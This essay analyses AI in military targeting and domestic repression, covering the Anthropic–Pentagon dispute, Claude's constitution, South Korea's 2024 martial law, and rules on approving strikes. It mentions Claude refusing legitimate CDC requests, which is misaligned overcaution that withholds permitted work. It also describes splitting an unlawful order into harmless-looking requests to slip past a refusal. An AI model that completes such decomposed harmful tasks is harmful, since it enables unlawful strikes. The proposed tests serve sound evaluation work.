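Suppliers know little about individual strikes. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once it was deployed. A safeguard in the government version gave each request a risk score, but the company could not see the scores. Nobody at Anthropic would have known if an officer had used Claude to summarise the outdated file on the school in Minab.

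The Pentagon also saw a threat in attempts to learn more about how it used AI. Media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role Anthropic's technology played in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running.

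He also objected to what he called an "approval role in the operational decision chain". By his account, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for permission to go beyond one of its two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operations. But such a call would have put its staff close to the lieutenant's position, because they would have known about a particular operation and could have refused before it happened.

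| | Analyst | Supplier | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a strike | Often the evidence itself, sometimes a fragment | Usually none until someone reveals it | Whatever users and other software feed into it |
| Time needed to refuse | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months | Seconds |
| How the army gets round a refusal | Assigns a colleague | Signs with another company | Retrains the model, switches to another or does the task by hand |

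A company that declines to build software for attacks without human approval could affect every later strike of that kind, whereas an analyst who withholds a target folder protects one building. The company's refusal works only if other companies decline too.

When a strike needs the work of several people, each of them adds a chance that someone will refuse. Interchangeable suppliers have the opposite effect. If each of k suppliers independently has a chance q of refusing a contract term, the military goes without only when all of them refuse:

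chance that nobody supplies it = qᵏ

If q is 20 per cent, a military with one possible supplier has a 20 per cent chance of being left with none, and a military with three has a 0.8 per cent chance. Michael told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, and that his first priority was to have several.

If one company holds out, others may find it easier to do the same, but if the government punishes that company, the others may give in sooner. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns.

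Their employees were less united. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. Contractors who work beside soldiers are probably the engineers most likely to see a doubtful target, but none is publicly known to have stopped a strike by refusing.

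### The soldier in Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The company uses it in training. The document says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters".

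Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives a reason for refusing that resembles Gene Sharp's argument that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers and officials have limited rulers' power by refusing to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to serve some of the same purpose.

The passage is about illegitimate power, so it would apply more clearly to an order to arrest opposition leaders than to a mistaken strike on a foreign warehouse. The parts of the constitution about avoiding harm might cover the strike. But a model would first have to detect the mistake, and it might have been given only a request to summarise some reports.

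The document may not apply to military versions of Claude. It states that it is written for the general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Time magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the version the military uses does not have the right to refuse. The company's statement is less definite and leaves open the possibility that a military model learns some of the same values.

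*The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) gives further evidence that the military version refuses less. It quotes legal filings in which Anthropic describes Claude in government settings as "less prone to refuse" requests that it would turn down from civilians. Some of those requests are presumably legitimate, such as analysing a foreign army's weapons. The filings do not show how the model would respond to an unlawful order.

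Much of Maven could not refuse. A computer-vision model that marks lorries in a photograph has no information about why someone wants them found. If a language model declined to help with a strike, the vision models and the tool that ranks weapons would keep working.

### Testing whether a model would refuse

No published test seems to check whether the models in Maven refuse unlawful military orders. Lin's order describes tests with a different purpose, in which Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies try a new Claude model on requests that imitate real work before the Pentagon uses it. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. They would probably reveal a tendency to refuse, and the Pentagon could then ask for a version without it.

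A useful test would give the model pairs of requests that differ only in whether the order is lawful. In one version of the warehouse folder, recent images show rockets. In the other, they show families sheltering inside, and the order is to attack anyway. To be useful to an army and still act as a check on unlawful orders, the model would have to help with the first request and refuse the second.

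The test should also include the unlawful order split into separate requests. A user could ask for a summary of the reports, then the time when the building is most likely to be full, then a list of available aircraft. Each request might look harmless. A model that refused the whole order but completed all the parts would stop only users who asked for everything at once.

Researchers would learn little about Maven from testing public models. They would have to test the military version with the same instructions and data that soldiers give it, and outsiders have no access to either.

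### Whether a company should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at AFPI, a think tank close to President Trump, makes the case more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Anthropic's chief executive.

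One reply is that Anthropic never had a veto. Its limits existed only in the contract, it had no technical means of enforcing them, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The outcome supports this view, since the Pentagon kept using Claude through the first weeks of a war and then replaced it. The view is less convincing for early 2026, when no other model was ready. A sole supplier that can refuse has real power over its customer, even if it can't turn the model off.

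A refusal to break the law is easier to reconcile with elected government than a refusal to do something lawful. Defenders of company refusals could also point out that nobody elected the lieutenant in Unit 8200, but he refused an order because he believed it was illegal. Anthropic's two limits would have applied even to uses that Congress and the courts allowed. This distinction is hard to apply because the Pentagon itself initially decides what is lawful, often in secret.

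Abiri thinks Anthropic resisted more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but he does not want the use of AI in bombing to depend on one executive's moral strength. He would leave the question to legislatures, treaties and the public. Klaassen and Schroeder add that a company can rewrite its principles whenever it likes. Google did this when it abandoned its promise on weapons. These criticisms are reasons to put limits into law, but they do not show that companies should accept any lawful use until those limits exist.

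### Whether training could remove a model's refusals

Each analyst on a staff of 20 might object to an order for a different reason, but 20 copies of one model are likely to respond to it in much the same way, so adding copies does little to raise the chance of a refusal. The supplier can also change every copy at once by training a new version, and the army can buy a different model. This has already happened to some extent with lawful requests, since Anthropic offers the government a version that refuses less.

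The uniformity has advantages. If a model reliably refused a certain kind of order, it would do so at every base and on every shift, whereas most analysts in the known cases complied. A model also has no career to protect, and a commander can't threaten it with prison.

Retraining also takes people and time. Anthropic's models do not change once they are deployed, so removing a refusal means preparing, testing and approving a replacement. Some of the engineers would know what they were removing, and any of them could object or tell the press. A commander who wants an unlawful strike tonight could not wait for that, but could turn to another model or a willing officer. The delay therefore protects people only if no substitute is available.

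### Refusals in a lawful war

In its opinion, the appeals court's majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an important operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At a hearing in May, two of the judges had called the technology unpredictable and a "black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

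Models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied afterward. A military unit under attack could not wait for such a fix.

Even a low error rate could make refusals a nuisance. Suppose staff send a model 100,000 requests, 100 of them unlawful, and it refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful ones and 1 per cent of the rest. It would refuse 90 unlawful requests and 999 lawful ones, so about 92 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes, and officers would soon learn to ignore them. If it refused only 0.01 per cent of lawful requests, about ten of its 100 refusals would be mistakes, and officers could take its refusals seriously.

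Lin's order answers part of the objection, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Unpredictability is therefore a reason for caution with all such models, including those that replaced Claude. An unpredictable model may also propose a wrong target, which is at least as dangerous as declining to propose a right one.

A model could decline one request without shutting anything down. It could give its reason and pass the request to a person, who could check it and then do the work by hand. This requires analysts who still know how to do the work and have time for it. An army that has laid off most of its analysts would find each refusal more disruptive and would have a stronger reason to insist on models that never refuse.

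## What replacing analysts would do for a leader who turns force on the country

The evidence from Maven and Lavender comes from foreign wars. A leader who wants to arrest rivals or crush protests at home also has to find and rank people, but needs police and soldiers willing to act against their fellow citizens.

### Why the effect might carry over

A government has to know who its opponents are before it can arrest them, and identifying them once took an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 residents, and roughly twice as many informers. Many of the employees opened letters, listened to calls and kept files. Any of them could have leaked a name or lost a file.

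A government could train a scoring tool like Lavender on known protest organisers instead of known militants. The government would also have tax, health and identity records, which an army rarely has for people abroad.

Forethought argues that loyal AI in government could help a leader watch and target political opponents even if the armed forces had no such AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that large bureaucracies are slow, which has always limited what leaders can do. Suppose a president wants to prosecute 10,000 critics for small mistakes on their tax returns. Auditors would need months to read the files, and some would notice that everyone on the list was a critic. A language model could do the first reading in days, and each auditor might then see too few cases to notice this.

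### Why it might not

Officers still have to make the arrests, however good the list is. If a team of four can arrest three people a day, arresting 10,000 people within a week takes about 1,900 officers, even if software produces the list in a minute. Those officers will see whom they are arresting.

The list may also be inaccurate. Suppose a country has 40 million adults, 4,000 of whom organise protests. Software that finds 90 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would list 3,600 organisers and about 400,000 other people. Such a list would be useless for arresting organisers, though the errors might not matter to a leader who wants to frighten the whole population.

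Analysts seldom stopped repression when they did this work by hand. Staff at South Korea's military Counterintelligence Command evidently did it, whatever they thought of it. A former head of the command is accused of keeping a political list of officers. The Asia Business Daily reports that the command's documents covered generals' hometowns, political leanings and ties to the ruling party, and that the command used them in reports on promotions.

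Soldiers may be less willing to use force against their own people than against a foreign enemy. In June 2020 President Trump reportedly demanded 10,000 active-duty troops for Washington and other cities during protests, and Just Security recounts that the defense secretary and the country's top general objected. But in May 1980 South Korean paratroopers killed more than 150 civilians in Gwangju.

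### Who refused in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission. At 01:02 the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law, and the troops soon withdrew. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 (JURIST, *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison*, 2026), and he has appealed.

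The table lists the people whom Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, credits with resisting.

| Person | Order or request | Response | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Let helicopters cross Seoul's airspace | Refused three times | Routine approval |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told troops to wait before crossing a bridge | Field command |
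| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki | Drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens | Responded passively | Field command |
| Seven legal officers in the Counterintelligence Command | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected that the search was illegal | Legal review |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young | Set up a joint situation room with the police | Reported that the order was illegal, and her corps sent no troops | Legal review |
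| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Arrest lawmakers and locate people on a list | Sent police to the Assembly but did not help with the arrests | Head of an agency |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help to arrest people on the list | Did not carry out the order | Deputy head of an agency |

Eight of these 13 people were military lawyers, and none was an analyst. Colonel Kim Moon-sang's task was the closest to a clerk's. He turned the helicopters away because nobody would say clearly why they were flying, and Won estimates that this delayed them by 40 minutes. They landed 82 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, the troops would have had about two hours to keep lawmakers out of the building. Software that cleared every flight with a valid military code would have let the helicopters through at the first request.

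The main targets were famous politicians, so nobody needed software to choose them, but finding them was difficult. According to The Asia Business Daily, Hong said the counterintelligence commander, Yeo In-hyung, told him that an arrest team had gone out but did not know where its targets were. Yeo wanted Hong to track them.

Yeo also asked the police to track 15 politicians. In The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Ji-ho's Side*, the police chief's lawyer says the chief refused twice in about 20 minutes. The chief later testified that he had told Yeo tracking required a court warrant. He also said that he had not refused out of a belief that martial law was illegal, and that he would have cooperated with anything the law allowed (The Asia Business Daily). He was following procedure, much like the colonel who controlled the airspace.

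Automation could have made the biggest difference here. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracked thousands of people at once for the Israeli military. With a similar program connected to South Korea's phone networks, Yeo would not have needed to ask the police or the intelligence service, and neither could have refused him.

Among those ranked below the commanders, the investigators whom the Counterintelligence Command sent to the election commission did the work most like an analyst's. In The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024), an opposition lawmaker says they stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. Their former commander said they never reached the commission (The Asia Business Daily). In both accounts, they did not take the servers.

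Members of the Defense Intelligence Command, by contrast, seized the election commission while carrying pistols, according to the South Korean news site Bizhankook. Experts told the site that the two commands' histories explained much of the difference. The government had broken up and reorganised the counterintelligence service after a scandal over an earlier martial law plan, and its members remembered the consequences.

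According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Investigation Headquarters*, the Defense Ministry's own investigators said they had refused several requests for staff before sending ten investigators, who had not been deployed by the time martial law ended.

### How far to trust these accounts

Many of the people who described their refusals were facing prosecution or public anger, so they had reason to exaggerate. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, said he was ordered to drag lawmakers out but "did not relay it", according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024). One of his brigade commanders, Lee Sanghyun, testified that Kwak did relay the order, in a call shortly before the vote. In The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade*, Lee says he passed it on to a battalion commander, then worried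 about its political implications and told his troops to leave the building. If Lee is right, the order was stopped lower in the chain of command than Kwak claimed.

The courts gave little credit for partial refusals. The police chief said Yoon had phoned him six times to order the arrest of lawmakers and he had not passed the orders on (The Korea Times). He still received 12 years in prison for his part in the insurrection. Kwak received nine years, the shortest of the five sentences in The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Even Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whom many South Koreans had praised, became a suspect in July 2026, the weekly magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported. The sentences give officers a reason to refuse the next such order before they send anyone.

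Refusals inside the government also weren't enough by themselves. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026), a guard describes holding on to two soldiers as they pushed past the staff. The 190 lawmakers who voted had to get into the building, and many citizens came out to support them. The officers who stalled gave these people time. A force that needed fewer officers' cooperation might have reached the chamber before the lawmakers did.

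### Software that lists people for the police

The best-documented case of software listing people for domestic enforcement is in Xinjiang, in western China. Police there have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones and home visits and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app and reported in 2019 that the app prompted officials to investigate people for behaviour as minor as using an unusual amount of electricity.

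According to a Chinese government bulletin leaked that year to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of those people to "education and training", meaning the region's internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of the people flagged.

The software compared the records and picked out names, work that would otherwise have needed a huge clerical staff. Officials still questioned people and decided whom to detain. Xinjiang also advertised tens of thousands of new police jobs in this period, so the automated lists gave a growing police force more people to detain rather than letting the government manage with a small one.

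In the United States, Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, also supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In April 2025 ICE gave the company a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform meant partly to help the agency decide whom to arrest first. The contract shows that a company can sell similar capabilities to an army and to a domestic enforcement agency, though not how many staff the software replaced. ICE officers still make the arrests, and deporting people under immigration law is different from rounding up a president's rivals.

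### Officials who keep only their signatures

A leader might not need to remove officials who could object if software controlled which options those officials had. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, November 2026) describes a government that keeps all its offices and whose officials still sign every decision, but no longer choose freely because automated systems determine which policies they can carry out. Agencies first come to depend on AI systems to carry out their orders. Officials then learn which orders the systems will reject and stop issuing them.

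Suppose an interior minister asks for a response to a planned protest, and the software offers plans to arrest 500, 2,000 or 5,000 people. The minister picks 500 and considers that moderate, but the software never offered a plan to arrest nobody. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out about research teams, whoever controls which options people see can shape a decision without the power to approve it.

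A US Army research project is developing software to generate and compare courses of action for commanders during live operations (Corbett, 2026, *AGAMOTTO*). The project is unfinished and concerns battlefield tactics, so it is only early evidence that officials elsewhere will choose from options generated by software.

Human advisers have always narrowed ministers' choices too. But a minister who distrusts one adviser can ask another, and an adviser whose plan never reached the minister can tell a colleague or a newspaper. Two ministers who consult the same software may see the same plans and have nobody to tell them about the ones it left out.

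Sahoo and Shenk make this point in an appendix and offer no evidence that it has happened. Their model covers whether civilian authorities can keep a computer program switched off, and they say it shows nothing about political outcomes. They also stress that "political power is not stored in a data centre". In their account, a coup still requires officials to cooperate and armed organisations to comply. An official given a short list of options can also reject them all, as long as they know enough to be suspicious.

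### What to measure at home

To judge the risk of domestic repression, an assessor should start by counting the separate organisations that must help before a leader can find and arrest someone. Wartime figures such as targets per day are of little use for this. In Seoul, Yeo had to ask at least two other organisations for help finding people. If one command can search phone records by itself, the count falls to one, even if every analyst in the country keeps their job.

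The assessor should also test whether the software enforces the rules that people used to enforce. An auditor could ask the system to track a fictional politician without a warrant and see whether it returns a location. The auditor could run the same test by requesting a flight without stating a purpose.

Another figure to collect is the number of people outside the leader's circle who can see a list and the reasons for each name on it. Hong disclosed the list of politicians in Seoul, and it became important evidence at Yoon's impeachment trial (Asia News Network's *Former South Korea deputy spy chief at center of ‘politician arrest’ note* (2025)). If a list stays inside one program, someone willing to disclose it might never see it. Forethought proposes that governments log all their uses of AI and that software automatically report suspicious ones to oversight bodies. Such logs could reveal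 more than human staff usually write down, provided the leader cannot delete them.

Independent staff could test whether officials still have a real choice by writing their own options from the same evidence and comparing them with the software's. An assessor would then count how often officials, after seeing both sets, preferred an option the software had left out. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that people who sign a decision must also see what is uncertain about it and be able to change or refuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that they need the competence and time to do so.

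A system used at home would get a perfect score for accuracy if it correctly identified every opposition organiser, so the assessor also has to ask which law, if any, each person it identified is suspected of breaking.

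## Setting how many people must agree to a strike

The main rules on military AI call for human judgment or responsibility, but none of them sets how many people must agree to a strike. An army could follow them all and have only one person approve each strike. Israel's older procedure for its target bank was stricter, because a senior officer and a lawyer both had to validate each target.

### The law of armed conflict

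Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the suspected rocket warehouse holds only flour for civilians, distinction rules out the strike. If it holds rockets, the attackers still have to consider the families in the flats next door. Software can estimate how many of them would die, but someone has to judge whether that is too many, because the law has no formula for it.

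Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. These duties therefore apply while staff identify the target and estimate civilian harm, and they continue until the strike. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept the basic duties as customary law.

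One commander could carry out all of these duties alone. The protocol requires armies to make legal advisers available but does not give the advisers a veto. The meaning of "feasible" is also open to dispute, since an army that chose to have few reviewers could say it had no time for a longer check.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

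That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The vagueness is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while planners may have days to study a warehouse, but it gives an assessor nothing to measure.

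The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, unless the deputy defense secretary waives the requirement for an urgent military need. The officials approve the type of weapon and never see the individual targets.

Maven probably falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. But under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its software points out and prioritises potential targets and an operator selects which to attack. If the Pentagon counted Maven and the missiles it helps to direct as one weapon system, the directive might apply.

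According to Just Security, it is unclear how to classify AI that proposes plans to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software-run "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The relevant staff would then have to be able to audit Maven's data sources. The three officials still would not have to approve the system, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from their review.

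The change also would not guarantee a human decision about each target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, with one decision. Just Security asks whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one if the formation scatters before the drones arrive.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps commanders accountable for lawful use but does not set how many people must approve a strike. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

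Other governments use similar language, and a single officer could satisfy any of their standards. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control".

### Lawyers and civilian-harm staff

Under the directive, lawyers must review each new autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon before the military buys it. The legal advisers and civilian-harm specialists who work with commanders have the separate job of reviewing particular strikes.

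Both groups have been under pressure. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The dismissals may have made some legal advisers on operations floors less willing to object, though they did not remove any of those advisers. The Pentagon also made deep cuts to its office for protecting civilians, and investigators later listed those cuts among the causes of the strike on the school in Minab.

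The Pentagon may also have fewer staff to test new systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth which civilian-harm staff handled the risks of AI decision-support systems, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any civilian-harm staff of its own. It is a good question, because we can't tell from the reported cuts how many lawyers and civilian-harm specialists still review strikes.

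### Proposals in Congress and Geneva

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI to allow human supervision and intervention, and to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

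Much of the text came from Democrats' bills, including one by Senator Mark Kelly, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision doesn't specify how many people must agree to a strike. The committee's draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

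In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule that only required more approvals would not address that concern.

The international talks are mainly about weapons that attack without a person approving the strike. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier. People chose the area and AI identified the targets, so people made their last decision before knowing who would be killed.

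Governments were due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to discuss a possible basis for a treaty on autonomous weapons (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026). It is unclear what they decided. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, still called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Even that ban might not affect Maven or Lavender, because a person formally approves the strikes they support.

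### The staff needed for two approvers

Suppose an army handles 400 targets a day, slightly more than the American average in the war with Iran. It requires two approvers for each, and each approver needs ten minutes:

400 targets × 2 approvers × 10 minutes = 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours

That is 17 people on eight-hour shifts, with about six on duty at any time. Different assumptions give these results:

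| Targets a day | Approvers per target | Minutes each | Hours of work | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 10 | 67 | 9 |
| 400 | 2 | 10 | 133 | 17 |
| 400 | 3 | 10 | 200 | 25 |
| 400 | 2 | 30 | 400 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 333 | 42 |

These are minimums, because nobody reviews targets for eight hours without a break. If each person managed six hours of review per shift, the army would need 23 people instead of 17. Giving everyone two days off a week as well would raise that to about 32. That is still only about a tenth of the staff reported at Israel's target centre early in the Gaza war.

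The delay to each strike matters more than the extra staff required. Two approvers add 10 minutes if they work at the same time and 20 if they work one after the other. If 100 nominations arrive together, six approvers would need about five and a half hours to clear them.

Approvers can examine planned targets before a war starts, which avoids most of this delay. A short final check would still be necessary in case a family had moved in. Twenty minutes could be too long when a rocket launcher is about to fire, so a workable rule needs an exception for immediate self-defence. But commanders might stretch the exception if they interpret self-defence as broadly as Wes Bryant did.

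### When two approvals amount to one

The argument for requiring a second approver is that either one can stop a strike, whereas an analyst who objects can often only delay it. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, partly to make it harder to use the weapons against domestic opponents. But each approver may check less carefully because the other is also checking. A commander could also replace an approver who refuses, unless the rule forbids this or requires the disagreement to go to someone more senior.

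Two careful approvers can make the same mistake if they rely on the same summary. Suppose Maven's language model summarises a month of reports on the warehouse. The summary mentions the lorries that arrive at night and an intercepted call about a "delivery", but leaves out a second call in which the driver complains about the price of flour. Both approvers spend ten minutes reading it and approve the strike. The record shows two independent approvals, although both were based on the same incomplete summary.

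Suppose 40 of the 400 nominations are wrong and one approver catches half of those, so 20 get through. A second approver who independently catches half of the rest would reduce that to ten. But if the summary reveals the mistake in only 20 of the 40 cases, and the first approver catches all 20, the second can't catch any of the other 20 from the same summary. Those 20 wrong nominations still get through, although the army has doubled its review time.

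An army could make the approvals more independent by giving one person the summary and the other the original reports and images. It could also hide each approver's decision from the other until both have decided, and choose approvers who answer to different superiors. If reading the originals took the second approver 30 minutes instead of ten, the total review time would rise from 133 to 267 hours a day, which would require 34 people.

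### Minimum times and visible evidence

A minimum review time would prevent approvals like those in Gaza that reportedly took 20 seconds. The software could keep the approval button locked for ten minutes but let the reviewer reject a target immediately. However, a reviewer could open the folder and let the time pass without reading it. A fixed minimum also wastes time on simple cases, such as a tank that is firing, and may be too short for a block of flats, so setting different minimums for different kinds of target would help.

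Showing reviewers the evidence would probably do more good than making them wait. For each claim, the screen could show the original image or report, its date, and whether a person or a machine produced the finding. Someone reviewing the school in Minab as a target might then have noticed how old the information was.

Secrecy is a serious objection because some evidence could expose an informant, but the software could still show a source's date and type without naming anyone. If checking the originals took each approver two more minutes, 400 targets would require 160 hours a day instead of 133, or 20 people instead of 17.

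### Records that outsiders can check

Recording rejection rates takes no extra time if the software does it. But officers who know that their superiors are watching the rate may reject a few good targets to look careful, or approve bad ones if their commander dislikes rejections. Testing the officers with false nominations would reduce this problem.

Logs matter most when the people who approve strikes cannot alter them. Forethought proposes treating logs of the government's AI use as federal records, and giving the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine national security AI. An army with 400 targets a day would create 146,000 files a year, far too many to read. Reviewing a random 1 per cent sample, at an hour per file, would take 1,460 hours, less than one person's full-time work for a year.

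This would not slow a strike, but it would not stop one either. Legislators could leak secrets or ignore abuses by a president of their own party. An enemy who obtained the logs could learn how the army finds its targets. Auditors with security clearances working inside a secure building would lower that risk, but their findings would be harder to publish.

### Channels for people who object

Forethought also wants to let national security whistleblowers take concerns directly to Congress. American analysts who reported civilian deaths in Syria might have used such a channel when the military ignored their reports. The channel would not delay any strikes, because people would mostly use it after a strike.

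If a channel for objections is meant to prevent a strike, an objection made through it must be able to pause the strike. Otherwise, an objection like the Unit 8200 lieutenant's would only give superiors time to replace the objector. The rule could require the strike to wait until someone outside the commander's staff had answered the objection.

A 30-minute pause for one target in 100 would affect four of the 400 targets a day. Some of those strikes might be urgent, and an objector could use pauses to obstruct a lawful war. Capping the length of each pause would limit the harm, and the reviewer could dismiss a weak objection early.

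### AI that follows the law as well as orders

An army that replaces people with software could train the software to refuse unlawful requests, as those people could have done. Forethought calls this "law-following AI" and lists unsolved questions, including which laws a model should follow and how it should decide whether an action would probably break them. Proportionality would be especially hard to judge, because lawyers with the same facts can disagree about what harm is excessive.

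A narrower version is more practical. The model could block a nomination if the building is on the no-strike list, the newest image is a year old, or an approval is missing. These checks would take seconds. If they flagged 5 per cent of 400 targets a day and a person spent ten minutes on each flagged target, the reviews would add a little over three hours of work a day. The checks would catch breaches of procedure, but not an approver who lies about the evidence.

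The White House memorandum seems to allow this. It requires that military AI operate lawfully and remain controllable, and that no company be able to disable or secretly change a system that troops depend on. Refusals that the government had tested and approved would fit those terms better than ones a supplier added by itself. But the government could also remove the refusals it had approved, unless Congress wrote them into law.
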